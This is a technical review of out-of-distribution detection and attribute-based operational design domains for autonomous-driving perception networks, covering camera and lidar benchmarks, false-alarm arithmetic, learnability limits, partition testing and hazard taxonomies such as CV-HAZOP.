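AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Driving benchmarks usually also report FPR95, the share of familiar pixels or points that the detector wrongly flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some studies of image classifiers instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar ones that it also accepts.

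When unfamiliar points are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC but low precision. In the validation recordings of the lidar benchmark described below, only 87,499 of 193.9 million points, about one in 2,200, belong to unfamiliar objects. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a 2025 detector called REL reaches an AUROC of 97.9% on these recordings but an average precision (AP) of 10.7%, because false alarms on even a small share of the familiar points outnumber all the unfamiliar points.

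### New objects, changed conditions and errors

An input can be unfamiliar because it shows a class that the network never learned, such as the armchair (semantic shift), or because it shows a familiar class under changed conditions, such as a car in a brighter picture (covariate shift). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs on which the network errs, whatever their origin, rather than for either kind of shift. They call the set of inputs that a given network labels correctly its "model scope", which is a strict version of the competence region.

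A network that classifies small photographs illustrates the difference between unfamiliar inputs and misclassified ones. Its accuracy is 93.7% on ordinary test images, 80.4% when a program doubles their brightness, 55.2% at three times the brightness and 37.9% at four times. A detector that flags every image of doubled brightness discards about four correct answers for each error it stops. The network also misclassifies 6.3% of the ordinary test images, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of these because they are familiar. It also misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

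When an object belongs to a class the network wasn't trained on, the network's label is always wrong, but the error is not always dangerous. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a lidar network labelling an armchair as road, which would lead a car to drive into it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network labelling a chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty, in which case the car would probably go round it.

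Guérin and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs overlap with network errors by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which identifies every image from outside the training data. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse with changed conditions and adversarial attacks.

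That 7% depends on the mixture of images and would be much larger in ordinary driving. Suppose the network misclassifies 630 of 10,000 ordinary images and all of 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect detector of new classes would catch 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With the same ordinary images but only 100 images of new classes, it would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

Unfamiliar inputs are still a useful hint that a model may fail. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) found far more failures in scenes with unusual objects than in regular ones. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images differed from the ranking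 for detecting errors, so the winner of an OOD benchmark may not be the best error monitor.

### Camera benchmarks

Fishyscapes, one of the two best-known camera benchmarks, has two parts. Static pastes unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes street scenes, and Lost & Found consists of real photographs of objects that people placed on roads. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has an anomaly track of 100 web photographs, in which any previously unseen object counts as an anomaly. Its obstacle track has 412 photographs, mostly of small objects on the road, and 85 of them show night or bad weather, according to *RbA* (2022).

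Results on these benchmarks have improved sharply. In the *OoDDINO* (2025) comparison on Lost & Found, the plain confidence score has an AP of 40.3 and an FPR95 of 10.4%, while the best method, from 2023, has 70.6 and 2.5%. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.1 and 1.1% for UNO, a 2024 method, after adding a step that averages the score over whole objects. The SAFe detector leads the obstacle track with an AP of 95.5 and an FPR95 of 0.04%. On the anomaly track, UNO is still ahead with 96.3 and 2.0%, compared with 95.9 and 4.1% for SAFe.

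SAFe takes its features from DINOv3, which was trained without labels. Small networks estimate how probable each patch's features are for each known class, and improbable patches get high anomaly scores. SAFe then averages the scores within each object outlined by another model, SAM3, and clears them wherever SAM3 detects road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. Clearing these scores removes many false alarms, but it would also remove a hazard that SAM3 misclassified as road.

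The detectors in these comparisons are usually trained on Cityscapes, so their scores reflect the effects of both unfamiliar objects and a change of camera and place. ISSU, a larger benchmark with its own training images, allows researchers to separate the two effects. The table gives results from Delić and colleagues for unfamiliar objects in ISSU's "static" subset.

| Detector | AP, trained on ISSU | FPR95, trained on ISSU | AP, trained on Cityscapes | FPR95, trained on Cityscapes |
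|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1 | 3.9% | 56.4 | 80.7% |
| EAM | 76.8 | 4.2% | 54.5 | 95.4% |
| SAFe | 58.8 | 17.7% | 32.1 | 16.9% |

Both halves of the table use the same test images and objects, but RbA flags 4% of the ordinary pixels if it was trained on similar streets and 81% if it was not. A new camera supplier or a new city could therefore make such a detector raise an overwhelming number of false alarms about cars and pavements. DINOv3's features seem to protect SAFe from this, but they come with a much higher false-alarm rate on familiar streets. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, so for now it is only suitable for searching recordings.

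Some newer test sets vary objects and driving conditions at once. One test set in *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) adds unfamiliar objects to 200 real street images that include various weather conditions and night scenes. Such images show the tension clearly, since a network should still recognise a car in snow while its monitor flags the sofa next to it.

### The lidar benchmark

For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. They recorded 70 sequences, two with objects found on public roads and the rest with objects they had put there. A scan has around 100,000 points, and a typical object has fewer than 50. The evaluation leaves out objects with fewer than five points and anything more than 50 metres away.

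The first results were poor. The team adapted five standard methods from camera research, and the best, an ensemble of three networks, reached an AP of 5.2. RbA, which does well on camera images, scored 0.8. Progress since then has been fast, as the table shows. Its last column gives the share of objects that the detector outlined with an overlap of more than half.

| Detector | Recordings | AP | FPR95 | Objects found |
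|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks (2025) | Hidden test set | 5.2 | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues (April 2026) | Validation set | 74.2 | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues (April 2026) | Hidden test set | 61.3 | 3.3% | 25.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) | Validation set | 90.0 | 0.08% | 65.7% |

The detector of Li, Xiang and colleagues found half the objects in the validation recordings but only a quarter in the hidden test set. Jiang and colleagues give no test-set result, so their 65.7% may be optimistic in the same way. Even an FPR95 of 0.08% corresponds to about 79 false points per scan against 42 correct ones, so two-thirds of the flagged points would belong to ordinary objects.

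Much of the improvement came from artificial anomalies. Li, Xiang and colleagues raise patches of road points by a smooth random amount and train the detector to flag the resulting lumps. The AP was 2.1 when their only examples of unfamiliar objects were unlabelled ones in the training data, such as bins and lamps, and 74.2 with the lumps and their other improvements. The training apparently works for real chairs and buckets because they also stick up from a flat surface. A flat hazard, such as a missing manhole cover, would be a harder test.

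### Inputs close to the training data

Nekrasov and colleagues chose objects that do not occur in the training data and excluded unusual situations such as collisions. A pickup towed backwards or a person lying beside the car would not count as an anomaly. The benchmark therefore contains few near-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. Inputs of this kind caused several of the failures in the recall files.

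Experiments with image classifiers show why such inputs are harder to flag. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the two had nearly the same features.

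A further experiment tested whether any score could do better by training a simple classifier on the features, with labels showing which images were familiar. No score based on those features can separate images that this classifier cannot. In a difficult test with ImageNet as the familiar data, the shortfall was still more than 5 percentage points of AUROC for the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data.

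Actual scores fall well short of that limit because they give weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know the hazard in advance to choose them.

Inputs far from the training data are usually easier to detect, but not always. A network that only distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

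### Limits in principle

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any method could solve the problem in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) continues that work. Both measure a detector h by its overall risk,

R(h) = (1 − π) · R_in(h) + π · R_out(h)

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R_in the error on familiar inputs and R_out the error on unfamiliar ones. The difficulty is that training data contain only familiar inputs, so the developer can estimate R_in but has no information about R_out.

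Suppose each input has a single numerical feature, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. In one city the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 8 and 13, and in another between −3 and 2. The best detector for the first city flags everything above 8. Its only errors are the 20% of familiar inputs above 8, which make up 10% of all inputs. The best detector for the second city flags everything below 2 and is also wrong on 10% of inputs.

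A developer who has only familiar data sees the same data in both cities. Flagging everything outside 0 to 10 gives a 20% error rate in each. Flagging everything between 8 and 10 as well lowers the error rate to 10% in the first city but raises it to 30% in the second. Additional familiar data would not help, because the two cities differ only in what is missing from the data.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, this problem disappears, but the 2024 paper proves that another remains. In one of its settings, a family of detectors can learn the task in every such case only if it contains practically every possible function of the input, and real networks are more restricted than that. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) argues that this requirement is too strict. If the amount of data needed may depend on the unfamiliar inputs, rather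 than one amount having to suffice for all of them, several of the negative results become positive. The two-city example would remain unlearnable even then, because no amount of data is enough.

These theorems concern guarantees for all conceivable unfamiliar inputs, whereas a car meets particular ones. Li, Lu and colleagues make a more practical criticism. They argue that a confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the features are unusual, but neither directly estimates whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They also object to the common remedies.

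- Ensembles measure how much separately trained networks disagree, and this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble what comes later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers in that class flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters.
- Training a network to be unsure about outside images cost it more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions.
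- A model that estimates how probable an input is can get better at that task and worse at detection.

A simple case from their paper illustrates the last point. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve around 2. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and +2 as equally improbable, although unfamiliar values almost never occur near −2. Ranking values by how improbable they are under this model gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them from low to high gives 0.92.

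The 2026 driving results partly resolve this. Li, Lu and colleagues recommend training on many classes. Features learned without labels go further, because the network has not been trained to discard information that doesn't help separate 19 classes of street object. In a test with a single density model, Delić and colleagues raised AP from 27.6 to 77.5 and cut FPR95 from 36.6% to 3.4% by replacing features from a labelled ImageNet network with DINOv3's. Density estimates that fail in general thus work quite well with these features on this kind of scene. The results with artificial lumps in lidar scans also suggest that an "anything else" class is workable when the hazards share a shape. But Jiang and colleagues report that their detector may still miss objects whose features resemble normal patterns, which is the same near-distribution problem.

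### 1,800 alarms an hour

A developer cannot set a detector's threshold for road use as FPR95 does, because that requires a sample of the unfamiliar objects the car will meet. Developers often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar data instead. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate gives 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, which is too many for a car to brake for each. If one unfamiliar object appears each hour, stays in view for three seconds and triggers the detector in 95% of those 30 frames, fewer than 2% of all alarms are correct.

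Published per-pixel or per-point rates do not translate directly into alarms per frame, because software first groups the flagged points into objects. On the STU validation recordings, the detector of Jiang and colleagues reported 331 false objects in 1,960 scans, which would be about 6,100 an hour at ten scans a second. Some of these were real hazards that the detector outlined poorly, but the rate would be on a similar scale without them.

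Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most false alarms if they were independent from frame to frame, but they rarely are, since an odd patch of tarmac looks odd in every frame. If they were independent, three in succession would occur with a probability of 0.05³, which leaves about 4.5 an hour. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres. If each false alarm instead lasts two seconds, the 1,800 flagged frames an hour form 90 episodes of 20 frames, and the three-frame rule removes none of them.

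Combining frames can still improve the score itself. When Jiang and colleagues averaged each point's score with those of matching points in up to four earlier scans, AP rose from 76.1 to 83.6 and FPR95 fell from 1.9% to 0.9%. Sparse lidar points land on slightly different parts of an object in each scan, so part of the error is random and averages out.

Adding a second sensor involves a similar choice. Suppose that camera and lidar detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, and that their errors are independent. If the car reacts only when both raise an alarm, 90 false frames an hour remain and detection falls to about 90%. If it reacts to either, detection rises to 99.75% but false alarms nearly double, to 3,510 an hour. In *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the lidar detector flagged smoke that was invisible in the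 camera image, which a car would react to if either alarm were enough. It also flagged a large box that the image classifier accepted as normal, which a car would ignore if it required both alarms.

Software can also combine the sensors before it computes a score. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) lets images from eight cameras adjust the lidar features by at most 10%, so that a faulty camera cannot override the lidar. On STU, FPR95 fell from 34.9% for the published lidar detector to 10.6%, and the number of ordinary points flagged fell from 67.5 million to 20.6 million, though part of the gain came from adapting the lidar network to the new data. The system processes 21.8 frames a second, and with missing or misaligned cameras it still did better than with lidar alone. But the best lidar-only detector has an FPR95 of 0.08% on the same recordings, so improving the method has so far helped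 more than adding a second sensor.

The man in the grey coat is a different case because a second sensor can help detect him without any measure of familiarity. His coat matches the shutter in the camera image, but about twenty lidar points place him in front of it. If the camera's object list has no entry at that spot, the mismatch is a warning. This check would also react to ghost returns from shop windows, and it would have to run in every frame of an ordinary street.

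## Whether a readable list of attributes can describe where a network works

The limits of novelty detectors are a reason to return to attribute lists and improve them, for example by adding the contrast between a pedestrian's clothes and the background. How far the lists can be improved depends partly on the network and partly on logical constraints that apply to any list.

### Uniform and mixed cells

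A network's competence region is the set of sensor inputs on which it succeeds. A list of attributes describes this region exactly if an input's attribute values are enough to tell whether the network succeeds on it. This requires that, for each combination of attribute values, the network either succeeds on every input with those values or fails on every one.

The stop sign with and without stickers is one example of a mixed cell, and ordinary video provides others. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) discusses a network that identifies a pedestrian in one frame and misses the same pedestrian in the next. Two consecutive frames from one street nearly always share every attribute value and so fall in the same cell, which then contains both a success and a failure.

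*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the ODD and the region a model has learned as two areas that do not coincide, using traffic signs as examples. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it from a handful of training images. The training settings may also leave the model unable to recognise some other sign. Each of these gaps covers a whole kind of sign, so a developer who found one could add it to the list of attributes. A gap that includes some stop signs but not others is harder to describe.

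### How much of the failure a list explains

Real cells are mixed to different degrees, and the variance of F measures how much. If A is the cell of a randomly chosen input and m_A the failure rate in that cell, then

Var(F) = Var(m_A) + E[ m_A (1 − m_A) ]

Var(m_A) is the variance between cells, which is large if some attribute values have much higher failure rates than others. The other term is the variance within cells, which is zero only if every cell has a failure rate of 0 or 1.

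For a fixed network and fixed labels, variation in success within a cell, where all inputs share the same listed attributes, comes entirely from factors the list omits. The network gives the same output for the same input array. Random effects such as camera sensor noise are already in that array, so chance is not a separate explanation. If the network succeeds on one input and fails on another from the same cell, the two must therefore differ in something unlisted. If the network uses earlier frames, the input has to include them. The argument is only approximate when hardware gives slightly different results on repeated runs, or when people disagree about a label, such as whether a distant smudge is a pedestrian.

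When failures are rare, nearly all the variance lies within cells, even if the list is useful. Suppose ten cells are equally common, nine have a miss rate of 1% and one has 10%. The overall miss rate is 1.9% and the total variance is 0.0186, but only 0.0007 of that, or 4%, lies between cells. The list still identifies a condition that is ten times as dangerous as the others, and the developer can exclude it from the ODD. But the detector succeeds nine times out of ten even in the bad cell, so the list is much more useful for ranking conditions than for predicting individual misses.

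*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) applies the same kind of split to inputs that share a confidence score. In its example, a classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. The score is right on average, but it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do. Separating the two halves would then account for two-thirds of the variance in cancer outcomes within the group.

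They show that dividing the inputs into more and better-chosen regions reduces the unexplained remainder. A developer with labelled test data can calculate the remainder in each cell, which is m(1 − m), without learning what causes it. Adding attributes can always shrink the remainder, if necessary until every test image has its own cell, but the list then explains the test set perfectly without giving any information about new images.

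### From 2% to 21%

The unexplained part does harm when a hidden factor becomes more common, like the dark coats in the earlier example of a city in winter. Suppose a detector misses 2% of the pedestrians in one cell, such as dry minor roads at dusk. Half of these misses come from a hidden factor that affects 1% of pedestrians, all of whom the detector misses. It therefore also misses about 1% of the rest. If q is the share of pedestrians with the factor, the miss rate in the cell is

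m(q) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.0101

which gives 2% for q = 0.01. In a town where the factor affects 5% of pedestrians, the miss rate is 6%, and where it affects 20%, the miss rate is about 21%. The road type, the light, the rainfall and the coverage figure have not changed.

Collecting more data in the original town does not help, because a million pedestrians there would only give a more precise estimate of the 2%. A small sample may not include the factor at all. If the test set has 100 pedestrians in this cell, there is a 37% chance that none of them has it, and the measured miss rate would then probably be about 1%.

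A developer can predict the effect of a listed factor much better. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, calculate a network's overall failure rate as a weighted sum over cells,

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ the probability that the next input falls in that cell. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians on dry roads and 4% in rain, and 10% of the driving is in rain, the overall rate is 2.2%. In a city where 40% of the driving is in rain, it is 2.8%. The calculation needs only weather records, but it is valid only if each λᵢ stays the same after the move, which a hidden factor can prevent.

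Zhao and colleagues divide the input space much more finely than any ODD does, into cells so small that they assume all the inputs in a cell have the same true label. They then estimate how often the network errs in each cell. For inputs of only two numbers, they used 250 × 250 cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for small photographs they first compressed each image to 16 numbers and examined only the 23,000 most heavily used cells, which took 43 hours of computing at about 6.7 seconds per cell. The estimated error rate was 23%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set, partly because the method also tests many slightly disturbed versions of each image. Nobody could describe one of these cells in words, and the network's results inside them were still mixed.

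### Partition testing

Software engineers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its inputs or fails on all of them. If every class is homogeneous, one test per class is enough. If any large class is mixed, a successful test shows little about the other inputs in it.

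Hamlet and Taylor also explain why testers cannot expect to find homogeneous classes. A program has a finite number of faults, so some division of the inputs exposes them all, but a tester who does not know the faults does not know that division. To show that the classes are homogeneous, the tester would have to prove the program correct, which would make the tests unnecessary.

In simulations, dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class helped surprisingly little. When testers did not know where the faults were, the same number of randomly chosen tests was at least 80% as likely to find a failure. If a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, the tester can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests, drawn from the inputs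 that users supply.

The debate that followed was largely about when dividing the inputs helps. A small calculation shows the main points. Suppose users choose inputs from two classes equally often, and the program fails on none of the inputs in one class and 10% of those in the other. The table shows the chance that 20 tests find at least one failure.

| How the tester chooses 20 tests | Chance of finding a failure |
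|---|---|
| At random from all inputs | 64% |
| 10 from each class, in proportion to use | 65% |
| 18 from the sound class, 2 from the faulty one | 19% |
| 2 from the sound class, 18 from the faulty one | 85% |

Testing each class in proportion to its use is never worse than random testing, but it is often hardly better. The large gain comes from concentrating tests where failures are likely. Hamlet and Taylor recommend this too, and suggest targeting suspicious parts of a program, such as code by the least experienced programmer and code that has failed before. They still value partitions for debugging, finding forgotten requirements and seeking rare but catastrophic failures.

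By this standard, the attribute cells of an ODD are useful for finding problems, since engineers have good reason to suspect fog and low sun, but passing tests in every cell does not show that a network is reliable. A network's inputs are also harder to divide into sensible classes than an ordinary program's, because a program's branches and written requirements help engineers decide where the boundaries lie. An image detector usually performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, and nobody has a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that developers mostly use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification.

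### Asking the network instead

Ryan and McDermid (2024), safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying too heavily on a human-centred operating domain when testing a system leads to false confidence and missed hazards. Engineers can design a physical component for a range of temperatures and fit a simple sensor that detects when the temperature leaves that range, but they can't do the same for a neural network. Nor does a network understand the operating conditions in roughly the way the designers did, as a human operator does.

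Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled as a bus. A description of the street would be correct and complete by the usual standards, but none of its entries would lead anyone to expect that label. Ryan and McDermid also cite the Tempe crash. The photograph is a single image, chosen because it is amusing, and a developer could add "picture of a vehicle" to the list of attributes. In Tempe, the changing labels did much of their harm through the prediction software. Both examples illustrate the argument more than they support it, and the measured effects of backgrounds, camera settings and hidden subgroups are better evidence.

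Ryan and McDermid expect that a more formal ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes". They propose that developers use the human description to design the network, then analyse the trained network to find its actual domain. Safety engineers would examine each gap between the two domains and decide whether another part of the system can compensate for it. They would retrain the network only if the gap is dangerous and no better remedy exists. They would also monitor whether the vehicle leaves the actual domain, without assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people.

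Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. One difficulty they identify is translating the network's internal model into something close enough to the real world for a safety analysis, and the proposal largely depends on that translation. If it produces words such as "partly hidden bicycles", the result is a longer attribute list that may still omit something important. If it produces a boundary in a space of network activations, a safety engineer cannot easily judge whether the next town lies inside it. The slice searches described earlier are an early form of interrogation, and they found real weaknesses.

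### Rates instead of boundaries

A safety engineer may not need the exact boundary that much of this argument concerns. People do not expect a map of the situations in which a human driver will fail. Knowing that the failure rate is below some limit would be enough, and a developer can estimate that rate without knowing what causes the failures. In the town where the hidden factor affects 20% of pedestrians, a test with 300 labelled pedestrians from the cell would produce about 62 misses, compared with 6 in the original town, so the developer would notice the change without knowing what the factor is.

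A sample from the place of use replaces a complete list of attributes, at least for frequent failures. The sample has to come from that place, people have to label it, and the developer has to repeat the work when habits or seasons change. For very rare failures, the sample sizes that Hamlet and Taylor calculated make sampling this way impractical. For those failures, a list of attributes is useful because the developer can use it to choose which conditions to sample heavily.

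A list can also grow as engineers discover new causes of failure. Madala and Do describe how a cause that engineers had not thought of, such as a pedestrian in a reflective costume, becomes known once it has occurred. They note that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, recommends feedback loops to track such discoveries. Such feedback works best for causes that recur and that an engineer can recognise afterwards. Madala and Do add that new unknowns appear as the environment changes, and that engineers may be unable to reproduce some of those already seen on the road.

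Some of the work of writing the description can pass from experts to data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded operating condition as an anchor point. Each anchor gives any new condition x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the method combines the affinities into

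α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

The new condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. With two anchors and affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. If a condition known to be outside the ODD gets too high a value, the method narrows the responsible anchors. The method can capture interactions that experts find hard to specify, such as how a safe landing speed depends on both wind and visibility. But x still contains only parameters that somebody chose to record, so the method can improve the boundary over those parameters but can't add a missing one.

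Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aviation problem, and aviation is well suited to description by a readable list of attributes. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of conditions such as speed and altitude in which it can safely fly. If a network receives only a few such measurements, the list can include all of them, and the within-cell part of the variance disappears. This is not possible for a camera image, because no readable list can include everything the image contains.

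Another answer is to use other sensors, since the vehicle matters more than any one network. Madala and Do point out that a model using a different sensor may have no trouble with an object that another model misses. Suppose a lidar detector misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of the camera, and the car reacts if either detects someone. The combined miss rate is 0.1% in the first town and 1% in the town with the common factor. Both rates are much lower than the camera's alone, but the rate still rises tenfold between the towns.

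The gain shrinks if the same factor impairs both sensors. If that factor is a kind of dark coat that also reflects little infrared light, and the lidar misses 40% of the people who wear it, the combined rate in the second town is 8%. The result also depends on how the software combines the sensors. In an example from Madala and Do, the lidar detects a pedestrian, but the vehicle prioritizes the cameras and ignores the detection.

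### Complete, readable and checkable

To describe where a network works, a list of attributes would have to be complete, meaning that the network performs about equally well throughout each combination of attribute values. People would also have to be able to read the list, and the vehicle would have to be able to check it on the road in time to act.

| Description | Complete | Readable | Checkable by the vehicle |
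|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour | No | Yes | Yes, with a rain sensor |
| Image brightness, contrast and clearness within set limits | No | Hardly | Yes |
| The exact value of every pixel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clothing that stands out from the background | No | Yes | Only once the car has found the person |
| Scenes in which the detector misses nobody | Yes | Yes | No |

Exact pixel values give a complete description only in a trivial sense, because each cell holds a single input and nobody could record whether the network works on every one. The last row resembles NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility, which depends on how conditions affect the software. It is clear and covers every cause, but to apply it the car would need to know which people it had failed to detect.

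The clothing entry, "pedestrian whose clothes match the wall", is an ordinary phrase, and a test team could label images with it. But on the November side street, the car would have to detect the man in the grey coat before it could compare his coat with the shutter, and by then the attribute would be useless as a warning. The same applies to posture, partial occlusion and most other properties of an undetected object. Rain, darkness and road type do not have this problem because the car can determine them from a sensor, a clock or a map.

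A separate trained monitor could estimate such properties, but it too would work reliably only under some conditions. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural novelty detectors from their method because such a detector would need its own ODD.

The three demands may still be compatible. They are compatible when the inputs are few and measurable, and developers can also change the network to suit the list. Training on repainted images made classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape, which people find easier to name. Further training of this kind might leave failures that depend mostly on rain, darkness and distance, and a readable list would then be nearly complete.

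### After an update

Retraining can remove a hidden factor, but it also changes the weights and with them the competence region. Attributes such as light rain mean the same thing after an update, but the failure rates that the developer measured for each cell no longer apply. Ryan and McDermid note that a substantial change in the network's actual domain would mean revising the safety analysis and perhaps the design, so they want developers to limit how far each update shifts that domain.

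Readable descriptions learned from a network's failures also have to be redone when the network is updated. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find many groups of conditions, which people must then review, and that its results depend heavily on the quality of the human labels. A company that updates its detector every few weeks would have to repeat that review each time.

The overall figures may not show the change. Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each miss 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a cell, but only 120 of the missed people are the same. The miss rate stays at 2% and the coverage figure does not change, although the new version misses 80 people whom the old one detected. Running both versions on the same stored images would reveal those 80, and the developer could then look for what they have in common. The old tests are not enough on their own because,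 as Hamlet and Taylor argue, once developers have corrected the faults that a set of tests exposed, passing those tests is then weak evidence about the faults that remain.

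## Expert taxonomies with object-level and image-level descriptors

Experts can also list descriptors from what they know about roads, light and cameras, without waiting for a particular network to fail. Several groups have written lists that go well beyond ISO 34503. Scene-level descriptors, such as rainfall and road type, apply to the surroundings as a whole. The longer lists add object-level descriptors, which are properties of one object, such as a pedestrian's posture, and image-level descriptors, which are properties of the recorded picture or point cloud, such as its contrast.

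### Factors that engineers had already met

Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), collected the factors that had proved relevant in their work on autonomous vehicles. US guidance from 2017 had named road types, geography, speed ranges, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that these other constraints could be numerous and were hard to list without a lot of experience.

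Their list has four parts: the operating domain, the objects and events a vehicle must respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. The first part includes glare, vibration, blue stop signs and horizontal traffic lights. The second includes possible causes of false alarms, such as a bouncing drink can, a steel joint in a bridge or falling leaves. The faults include smashed insects and salt spray on a sensor, scratches, and a bent bracket. They also include "unknown bias" in the training data, which allows for hidden factors but doesn't identify anything a test team could look for.

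Koopman and Fratrik call their 2019 list "almost certainly incomplete" and add that handling every item correctly would still not establish safety. The list is mainly meant to keep developers from overlooking factors that others already know about. But knowing about a factor doesn't prevent failures. The list includes floods, construction zones and people directing traffic, all of which figured in Waymo's recalls in 2026.

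Merging taxonomies does not add factors missing from all of them. In *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) combined published taxonomies, looked for common patterns and filled gaps using engineering judgement. The top two levels of their combined taxonomy for road vehicles include sun angle and haze but no property of the recorded image.

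### From the light source to the algorithm

A systematic procedure can prompt experts to think of factors they have never encountered. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies one such procedure, the chemical industry's hazard and operability analysis, to computer vision.

1. Model how information reaches the software. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and enters a camera, which produces data for an algorithm. The researchers divided this path into seven locations, including one for interactions between objects and two for the camera.
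2. Choose parameters that describe each location, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has a transparency, a spectrum, a texture, wave properties and particles.
3. Combine every parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "close" and "faster".
4. For each combination, write down what the deviation could mean, what it would do to the picture and what hazard would follow.

The table gives four of the resulting entries.

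| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object | Texture | No | Software cannot match points between two cameras |
| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | Software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Details do not match because of underexposure |

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis for a year. The 884 combinations yielded 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. The list has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to a thesis on test data for dependable computer vision applications.

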